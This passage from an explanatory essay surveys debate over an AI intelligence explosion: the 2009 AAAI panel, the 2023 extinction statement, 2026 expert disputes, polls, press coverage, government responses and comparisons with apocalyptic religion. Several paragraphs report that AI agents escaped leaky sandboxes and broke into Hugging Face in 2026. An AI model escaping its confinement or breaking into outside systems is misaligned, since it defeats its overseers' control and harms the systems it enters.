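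Some advocates change their tone with the audience. In May, Clark (2026) told his newsletter subscribers in *Automating AI Research* that he had "reluctantly" come to see a 60% or greater chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. He wrote that he felt dwarfed by the implications and did not know how to wrap his head around them. Four months later he co-authored the paper with the four frictions and the wide intervals. According to GovAI's summary, that paper is for policymakers, "including heads of government".

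## How have scientists, the public and governments responded?

Heads of government have only recently begun to hear about the intelligence explosion. For most of the idea's history, mainly computer scientists judged it. A panel of leading researchers considered it in 2009 and was sceptical.

### The panel of 2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources).

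Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs did not give those reasons in their interim report. The closest they came was to remark that AI researchers openly found progress in the field somewhat disappointing. Slow progress by human designers was a fair reason not to expect an explosion soon, but it is weak evidence about what happens once machines are better than people at designing machines, which is the subject of Good's argument.

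Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish several kinds, so that technical work could show how likely each was. There was also support for research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. A second subgroup, which dealt with nearer-term dangers, imagined malware that could learn and reason about its victims over a long period and then secretly act against them. The subgroup recommended working on defences before any criminal had tried this.

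In slides for a later talk (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*), Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 came from outside AI and struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of attempts. This progress came from deep learning, which runs large neural networks on far more data and computing power than researchers had used before. Selman noted that many of his colleagues had abandoned neural networks and had not expected their success. That mistake is a reason to give less weight to the panel's confidence in 2009, though it does not make an explosion any more likely.

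### The statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among them, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. No leader of Meta signed. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun was absent. He then led Meta's AI research and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with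 Hinton and Bengio.

People with very different expectations could sign the sentence because it was short and gave no probability, date or remedy. It also did not mention superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, so a signatory might have been thinking of a machine that redesigns itself, or of a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a virus. The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023, but they don't show how many of them accepted Good's argument.

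That year, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers about the argument directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of those who answered thought an explosion at least 50% likely. The survey defined an explosion as a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A researcher could think this probable and still expect AI to take over the research only in the distant future. Even so, opinion in the field had moved a long way from the panel's scepticism.

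### The split of 2026

Horvitz helped write the September 2026 paper on automated AI research, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. So did Dawn Song of Berkeley, who had signed the 2023 statement and was by then also Meta's vice president of AI research. All the authors wrote in a personal capacity. The paper urges governments to prepare, whereas the panel behind Horvitz's 2009 report wanted to reassure people outside the field. Horvitz's own view may have changed less than this contrast suggests, because the 2009 report gave the view of the whole panel and the 2026 paper treats an explosion as far from certain.

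LeCun, who did not contribute to the paper, has become the best-known critic of such warnings. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had done "exactly what they've been asked to do". In his view, OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain software under test, and such incidents are "totally preventable". An OpenAI safety researcher had complained that week about the same security weakness and named it as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. He and the researcher disagree less about the facts than about whether companies will take the precautions available to them.

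His other argument concerns the technology. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he said at the Paris university Sciences Po in September that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. These models, which underlie today's chatbots and agents, mostly learn to predict the next word in a sequence. LeCun's company is working on "world models", which are supposed to represent how the physical world behaves and predict what will happen in it.

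LeCun returned to the point in November, after Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that AI still could not drive a car unaided in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

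LeCun's argument is good against Musk, because a proof shows ability in only one field. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop could start with a system that is good only at AI research, which has more in common with mathematics and programming than with driving. How well language models drive is therefore a poor test of whether they can do AI research without people. If they turn out to be unable to, LeCun will have been right about the explosion too.

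Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". He does not mind people discussing science fiction, but thinks it is very harmful when it dominates public debate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of language models, seems to think the technology is overrated, yet he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest systems.

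Some commentators accept part of the forecast. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a reader can accept the direction but doubt the speed. In September the economics writer Noah Smith published a guest essay by Ramez Naam, who argued that no explosion was imminent. By November, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) had come to doubt that the safety debate should be about the explosion.

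These positions are easy to miss because the dispute has become personal. LeCun calls Amodei "deluded" and accuses safety researchers of pushing the agenda of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly concerned with risks to humanity's survival. Jordan says the young employees who resign in protest are naive and enjoy the attention. On the other side, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable"; Pinker, a psychologist, doubts that AI is so dangerous. Such remarks might help explain why somebody holds a view, but they are not evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

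### What the polls measure

The Center for AI Safety presented its statement as an expression of public feeling, and claimed in the press release that 61% of Americans believed AI "threatens humanity's future". It did not name the pollster or quote the question. The figure matches a Reuters/Ipsos poll of about 4,400 American adults from the same month, in which 61% thought AI *could* threaten civilisation. That is a weaker belief, which a person might hold about any powerful technology.

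In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned, and most of the others felt both equally. This is solid evidence of unease but almost no evidence of what people think about superintelligence, since respondents may have been thinking of their jobs, their children's homework or fraud.

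The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI that autumn, around the time of its open letter against superintelligence. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build such AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who would accept the technology under a condition with people who reject it outright. The condition also sounds as if it has no drawbacks, and the figure might have been lower if the question had mentioned delayed cures or a rival country that would carry on. The institute's campaign is a reason to read the options closely, though it does not invalidate the answers.

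The wording of a question can change even specialists' estimates of the risk from AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 respondents, different groups of researchers answered one of two versions of a question about extinction. The first group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species, and their median answer was 5%. The second group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. Since wording can affect researchers' answers this much, a single percentage from the general public deserves a good deal of caution.

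Several observers believe that public opinion moved sharply in the second half of 2026. Forlini, who agreed with LeCun about the public mood but not about the danger, wrote in October that the public was "scared shitless". Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, mentioned "continued shifts in popular opinion" as part of a "preference cascade", in which people start to voice a view they had kept private because they hear others voicing it. If he is right, the public conversation may have changed much more than people's private beliefs. A pollster could test this by repeating the exact wording of a question asked before July.

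### How the news changed

Newspapers have been drawn to the dramatic version of the story since at least 2009. *The New York Times* reported on an AAAI panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) quotes. The panellists were sceptical about runaway machines and worried more about criminals misusing AI, a concern the article did cover. But anyone who read only the headline would have thought the panel had concluded roughly the opposite about runaway machines.

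In 2023 the extinction statement was front-page news, and some journalists were suspicious of it. In its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. By 2026 LeCun was making the opposite criticism, calling talk of extinction by Altman and Amodei "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

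Reporters had specific incidents to cover from July to September 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in early September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that employees of the leading companies believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini writes that Coxon's post brought effective altruism, until then little known to the general public, into the mainstream news. Cerf writes in the introduction to his interview with Jordan that alarmism had become the dominant discourse "in just a few weeks". This is a journalist's impression, formed as events unfolded, and testing it would require counting articles from before and after July and classifying them by subject.

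Individual articles show how the vocabulary reached general readers. In an opinion piece for *Arab News*, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh explained recursive self-improvement step by step and called the worst scenarios speculative. He also wrote that optimism had dominated public discussion of AI for years, which overlooks the coverage of 2023. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason why such questions no longer belonged entirely to science fiction. The break-in is relevant to whether people can keep capable systems under control, but it is hardly evidence of an intelligence explosion, because the agents escaped their confinement without designing better successors. Readers who meet both subjects in one article could easily mistake the incident for a sign that the explosion has begun.

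Reports on the September paper varied in a similar way. Stan wrote that automated research "could" set off an intelligence explosion, while Olson wrote that self-improving models "will" create one. Further down, under the label "Reality check", Olson added that the authors considered an explosion far from certain.

### What governments did with the words

Within two weeks of the extinction statement, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". This was stronger than the statement itself, whose signatories had asked for the risk to be a priority alongside nuclear war but had not said that the two dangers were equally great. The Center for AI Safety had already used stronger wording in the headline of its press release, which described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear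 War". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote Guterres's speech and object that he presented a divided field as if it had one opinion. Experts disagreed about whether advanced AI would be a threat or a blessing, and even about whether it would transform society at all.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. In the same speech she proposed a global panel of experts on AI and announced that European start-ups could train their models on the EU's supercomputers. She evidently did not take the warning as a reason for anyone to develop AI more slowly.

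Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and think that the language of existential risk has had real effects. They cite Bengio's appointment to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made their developers legally liable, but the state's governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues complain that such proposals divert attention from the harm AI already does. They also argue that the close ties of the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, though this is hard to reconcile with what President Trump has done since.

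On 26 September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". It does not require anyone to slow down, so it is consistent with his earlier statement.

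Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, which may have been its most practical effect. Rivals might otherwise hesitate to do this for fear of competition law. It also called on the companies to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, as Amodei had proposed earlier that month. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to run a "Super Intelligence Force", an appointment that Mowshowitz welcomed as excellent in *AI #189*.

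The same term caused a small diplomatic difference with China. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Axios and Reuters, the Americans said that both sides had agreed on the name, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. The Chinese statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments had promised to report incidents and keep talking, with the next exchange due by November, but they had not announced any limit on what their companies might build.

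Two years earlier Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had told Congress that people in policy circles often treated human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers pursued it as a serious goal. Governments have since adopted a term for even more powerful AI, but have attached few duties to it. They have been more specific about narrower dangers. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*, a round-up from about the start of December, that the US government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The appeal followed recent advances in code-breaking and cybersecurity, and organisations could start acting on it without first deciding whether superintelligence was coming.

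## Is belief in the singularity a kind of religion?

People who call belief in the singularity a religion usually mean it as an insult, but Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, meant it as a description. He uses the name Apocalyptic AI for popular writing on AI and robots that shares the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. If he is right, the singularity story owes part of its shape, and perhaps its appeal, to a much older one. That would not show that the forecast is wrong, although several writers, including Geraci at one point, have moved towards that inference.

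### Geraci's comparison

Apocalyptic texts such as the Book of Revelation express the belief that God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. Believers felt alienated from the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live in it in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) matches these elements to passages from Kurzweil and from Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robot navigation. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) set out the vision that Kurzweil later popularised.

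The ancient writers thought sin had tainted human beings, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil complain that biology makes people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. Both men think that creatures made of protein will never think as well as machines or last as long. Geraci sees a dualism here, in which the mind is valuable and the body holds it back.

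The heavenly new world that Moravec and Kurzweil describe is a world of computation. Moravec expects intelligent machines to spread across the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil writes that "dumb" matter will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and describes this as the universe waking up.

People would enter this world by uploading, or copying a mind from a brain into a machine. Uploaded people would have robot bodies at first and later no physical bodies, since Kurzweil says that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". They could make copies of themselves and so live for ever. Moravec and Kurzweil even expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. They can promise this because they think a person is a pattern in the brain and not a particular body, so an accurate enough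 replica is as good as the original.

Geraci also finds a parallel for God's plan. Apocalyptic writers thought God had fixed the outcome in advance, while Kurzweil relies on his law of accelerating returns, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis suggests that the laws of physics may make supremely intelligent machines inevitable. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both stories have two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. In the robotics books, technology first makes a paradise on Earth and then replaces biological life.

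These matches are close, and Kurzweil practically invited them by calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion. But the best ones come from four books by two men. Kevin Warwick, another author on Geraci's list, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains, and David Levy does not say clearly whether anyone will upload. The comparison also depends little on the intelligence explosion. A reader could accept every step of Good's argument without wanting to leave their body, or could hope that slow progress in neuroscience will make uploading possible. Geraci's evidence therefore bears mostly on the hope of uploading, which closely resembles the Christian hope of resurrection.

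Geraci also claims that these beliefs are "the result of" widespread Judaeo-Christian ones. Resemblance alone cannot establish this, because anyone who fears death might imagine escaping it with a promising new technology. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload one's mind by studying ancient Christianity, but he thinks its origin is clear in hindsight.

### The contrast with Japan

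Geraci looks to Japan for support, because its dominant religious traditions are different. In Shinto, a spiritual power called kami can reside in trees, rocks and things people have made. The roboticist Minoru Asada told an interviewer that Japanese people think everything has a soul, and so regard a machine as "a friend or partner". When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed before a golden automaton Makoto Nishimura built for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The engineer Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, although Geraci warns that this means less than it seems to, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has it.

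In all these examples the robot joins a world that is already sacred, and nobody has to leave their body or wait for the world to end. Geraci concludes that a society's religious context affects how it receives technology, and that there are alternatives to the apocalyptic story.

The examples show that alternatives exist, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the Western story, because Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion. Geraci also compares Japanese attitudes to factory robots and automata with American forecasts of superintelligence, which are different subjects. A better test would compare what Japanese and American authors have written about machines far cleverer than people. Geraci describes the research on Japan as tentative first steps that need considerably more data. Syed Mustafa Ali has objected that the analysis leaves out the history and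 politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson published his critique in their own symposium.

It is also uncertain how many people held the apocalyptic view. In a survey that Geraci advertised on robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, but they did not necessarily believe what they read. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed such claims before. Geraci sees a 2008 special report on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering society, as a sign of influence, though most of the contributors thought the event very distant or impossible. Stronger evidence is a 2007 report by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, which discussed the singularity and said that, because of it, nanotechnology's implications for society were hard to overestimate.

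### Stronger and weaker versions

In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble traced Western technology in general to religious aims, such as preparing for Christ's thousand-year reign or recovering the perfection that Adam lost. J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, apply this history to AI and ask what the singularity is "if not an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". Noble's history is hard to use against the forecast, because if religious hopes also inspired machines that worked, we can't tell from a religious motive which machines will fail.

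The jibe "rapture of the nerds" also compares belief in the singularity to religion. In the Rapture, as many American evangelicals understand it, Christ will take believers up to heaven before the worst troubles on Earth begin. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, similarly wrote that singularity books are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture are in evangelical bookshops. The jibe mocks the hope of escape, so it suits Kurzweil better than someone who expects to die with everyone else.

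Some people literally treat AI as a god. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a short-lived church, Way of the Future, to promote a godhead based on AI. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026) studied 2,051 texts from Reddit and found users who described AI as a saviour, a prophet or the Antichrist. They say the users' own religious language confirms that the comparison with religion was not imposed by the researchers. However, they collected the texts by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so they were bound to find religious language. The study describes such talk but cannot measure how common it is.

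In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the anthropologist Beth Singler and the psychologist Fraser Watts describe AI as a millenarian project, one that promises a coming transformation of the whole world. They write that its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future, and they compare AI to movements that flourish in times of social stress because they offer a rescue from outside. But the goal of any unfinished project lies in the future, as is true of nuclear fusion and was true of a malaria vaccine until a few years ago. The hope of rescue from outside is a more telling feature. It fits people who expect a superintelligence to solve climate change for them, but it is a poor description of the engineers who know that they will have to build the superintelligence themselves.

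In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues examined the grounds for belief in the singularity rather than its imagery. Their essay was called "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic", meaning that the belief rests on faith without adequate evidence or argument. They treated the singularity like a reported miracle, a momentous event that nobody today can observe, and asked what could justify believing in it. They found neither a sound deductive argument nor good empirical evidence. They concluded that people had no right to be confident the singularity would happen, but they did not rule it out.

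This criticism is more useful than a list of parallels because believers can answer it with evidence. It also applies to some believers more than others. Good's "unquestionably" is easy to criticize because he left out a premise. Chan and colleagues, who published 14 years after Bringsjord's essay, use data to make estimates and admit that the estimates may be wrong. Their evidence is thin, but someone who believes only as much as it supports is not a fideist.

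Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who contributed to the same volume as Bringsjord, asked whether the hope of living on as software was science or faith. An old puzzle shows why engineers would struggle to settle the question. If a technician copies a woman's mind into two machines, each copy will remember her childhood and claim to be her. But the copies are two people, so they cannot both be the woman who was scanned. If neither is, it is hard to see how she would have survived if the technician had made only one. Better scanners won't help, because the disagreement is about what a person is. Someone who would stake their life on an upload is relying on a philosophical theory, which can reasonably be called faith. But doubts about uploading are not reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, which needs only machines.

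Whether any of this amounts to a religion depends on how religion is defined. Geraci borrows a definition from David Chidester, who describes religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but it is so broad that a seminar on animal minds arguably would too. Under a narrower definition that requires worship or a god, Levandowski's church would count as religion and Kurzweil's books probably would not. We can't learn how likely an intelligence explosion is by choosing between these definitions.

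### Salvation and extinction

Geraci based his comparison on books that promise immortality, and critics have since extended it to people who expect AI to kill everyone. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a millenarian plot in six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a supernatural rescue and a utopia. In Thelot's AI version, superintelligence is the threat, the researcher who solves the alignment problem is the rescuer, and the utopia is an age of abundance in which people live forever as digital minds.

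The AI story fits the Christian plot so well because Thelot combines two accounts. The imperfect body at the start and the digital paradise at the end come from Moravec and Kurzweil, while the threat in the middle comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Some people believe both accounts, but the argument Yudkowsky makes with Soares depends on neither the beginning nor the end. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Yudkowsky and Soares think a treaty could prevent the cataclysm, and that nothing good would follow if it happened.

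Accounts of extinction do share some features with Revelation. In both, ordinary history ends in a single event, time is short, a minority has understood the danger, and everyone else must change their ways. But Geraci's three marks are all missing or much weaker. Their writers need not feel alienated from the present world, which they are trying to save, and they promise no perfect world or new bodies. There is no judgement either, because the machine kills the people who warned against it along with those who built it. Nobody who accepts the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can welcome the end it describes, as early Christians could welcome theirs.

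The abundance version falls somewhere between the two. Altman promises a transformed world, but people live in it in their old bodies.

Stated probabilities, revisable dates and conditional claims fit neither story well. Clark gives a percentage, Chan and colleagues state their conditions, and Vinge named evidence that would count against him. Revelation contains none of these, because it presents the outcome as already decided by God. Kurzweil's forecasts are much closer to prophecy in this respect, since he treats his trend as a law and has kept the same two dates for two decades.

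But conditions alone do not make a claim scientific. A warning that disaster will come unless people change is one of the oldest forms of prophecy. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. A percentage does not help either if nothing could lead its author to revise it. Conditions and percentages make a forecast more scientific when they allow the forecaster to be corrected, and readers have to check this case by case.

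Warnings about climate change and nuclear war are a good test of the comparison with religion, because they have much the same structure as warnings about AI. Campaigners against nuclear weapons describe a sudden fire that could end civilisation, and since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has shown the danger on a "Doomsday Clock" set a little before midnight. Climate activists speak of a damaged world, dwindling time to act and a need to give up harmful pleasures. Geraci and Robinson note that people now use "apocalypse" for nuclear war and ecological disaster as readily as for the work of God. But the warheads exist, and thermometers record the warming. Both well-founded and baseless warnings can take this form, so the form doesn't show whether a warning is well founded.

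The comparison with nuclear weapons does not make warnings about AI any better supported. Physicists can calculate a warhead's blast from tests, but nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and estimates of whether one can occur come from a few short series of data. A critic can point out this difference without mentioning religion.

### What a resemblance can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence, but benzene does have a ring, and chemists believe this because of experiments. Similarly, an engineer who expects an intelligence explosion only because he grew up on sermons about the end of the world could still be right.

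Thelot commits the fallacy fairly openly by writing that the similarities "indicate that the warnings are of less concern in the making of policy". An official would need to know whether the warnings were true before giving them less weight. Geraci was more careful in 2010, wanting the public to debate the religious content of robotics books whether or not their predictions were accurate.

Geraci went further about eight years later in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he says that the connections between robotic and religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies", because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. This argument rests on the track record of such predictions rather than on where the belief came from, so it deserves a separate answer. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world,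 which is a good reason to doubt the next preacher who predicts a date.

The record of failed predictions is a weaker reason to doubt a forecast of human extinction from AI. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so any record people can read will contain only failures. The methods also differ, and Geraci grants that measured trends in technology are at least more promising grounds for a prediction than a vision in the night. His better objections are that exponential growth cannot continue for ever, that resources run out, and that extending a curve does not predict surprises, none of which has to do with religion. He also remarked that in 2018 the future Moravec predicted looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That is still true of uploading, but machines have since become much more capable.

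The origins of a belief matter when people are asked to take it on trust. If a man would predict the end of the world whatever the evidence, his prediction is not evidence for or against it, and his listeners should look for evidence elsewhere. Most readers cannot check the arguments about an intelligence explosion and have to rely on experts, so signs that a religious hope is guiding a particular expert are relevant to them. Kurzweil, who hopes to escape death and bring back the dead, has an obvious reason to want his predicted dates to be early. Such a hope is much harder to find in Horvitz, who helped to write both the sceptical report of 2009 and the 2026 paper expressing concern.

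### Failed dates and *When Prophecy Fails*

Forecast dates for thinking machines have passed before, including Good's guess of 1978, and the idea has survived. Many educated people would explain this with *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and said flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood was off. According to the book, the committed members then believed more firmly than before and eagerly sought converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. Festinger attributed such behaviour to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding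 beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. People who have given up a great deal for a belief may find it easier to recruit others than to admit a mistake.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes nearly all of this, using the researchers' own notes, which an archive in Michigan had recently unsealed. The group was already looking for converts before the date of the expected flood. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and three days before the date Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing". The researchers also judged similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her prediction to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and they counted this in the quiet period. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they presented this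 as an example of how the group tried to win converts.

The researchers also influenced what they had come to observe. *Alarm Bells Went Off*, an article on the science news site The Debrief, reports that they and their paid assistants made up about a third of the members. One assistant invented a dream about a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought him spiritually important. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken came back and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened, and only then wrote the message about the light. The episode therefore does not show what the believers would have done by themselves.

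Kelly is less convincing about what happened afterwards. He says the members quickly abandoned their beliefs and Martin recanted. The group did break up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected saucers to pick her up physically. That sounds more like reinterpretation than an admission of error. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted, and infers from their silence about the prophecy that they gave it up. All three continued to believe in messages from space, and Martin spent much of her later life passing them on. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs had deepened, and that flaws in this study do less damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance than Kelly seems to think. Laboratory experiments also support the theory.

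Studies of other groups do not support the book's main claim either. Kelly cites a study of Pentecostals who expected an apocalypse and did not preach more when it failed to come, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and two studies in which Jehovah's Witnesses sought converts less actively or less successfully after a failed date. Scholars still disagree about whether such groups usually survive. Dawson (1999) reviewed the literature and concluded that many do. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that survivorship bias has misled scholars, because a group that collapses within a month seldom leaves anyone to interview. He says that of five groups an earlier review had counted as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many of its members, and he could not find out what happened to another.

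Martin's followers are therefore not good evidence that people who expect a singularity will believe in it more strongly each time a predicted date passes. The rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong where much of the argument about AI catastrophe developed, also has a mistake to correct. A discussion there, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out that Yudkowsky relied on the book in an essay on how groups become more extreme. One contributor added that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues responded to the failure of their own prediction by persuading others that it was true.

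Martin still offers a limited parallel, because she gave up her date and kept her wider beliefs, much as later writers dropped Good's date of 1978 and kept his story. But she is only one case, and the history of AI is also subject to survivorship bias, since historians quote the writers who kept the idea alive. A fair count would include everyone who expected thinking machines by 2000 and quietly lost interest.

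A forecaster can change her date in good faith. She should make it later if she learns that the problem is harder than she thought, and earlier if she sees unexpected progress. A date is more suspicious if it only ever moves later, or if the forecaster never said what would change it. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and the end of Vinge's range are both only a few years away, so readers will soon see whether either needs revising and, if so, which kind of revision follows.

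## What part do emotion and community play?

Forecasters' feelings about a forecast and the audience they have for it both affect how honestly they revise a predicted date that turns out to be wrong. Hope or fear can keep an idea in someone's mind, and friends who share the idea can make it seem obvious. But fear can also be a reasonable response to evidence, and people who have seen the same evidence often become friends.

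### Hope at a conference, despair on a forum

In research published in 2019, the anthropologist Beth Singler, who later called AI a millenarian project, studied two groups. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university as a participant observer, joining the discussions she was studying. On LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, she mostly read without posting. She presented the conference as an example of hope and the forum as an example of despair.

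About 60 people came to the conference. Most were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, argued that people have a duty to end unpleasant experience in all sentient beings, partly by using technology to make people happier from birth. Others brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. E replied that happier people would be more active and less submissive. He also told the audience, mostly aspiring academics, that they should do more than write journal articles. The participants expected humanity to change beyond recognition and leave the Earth.

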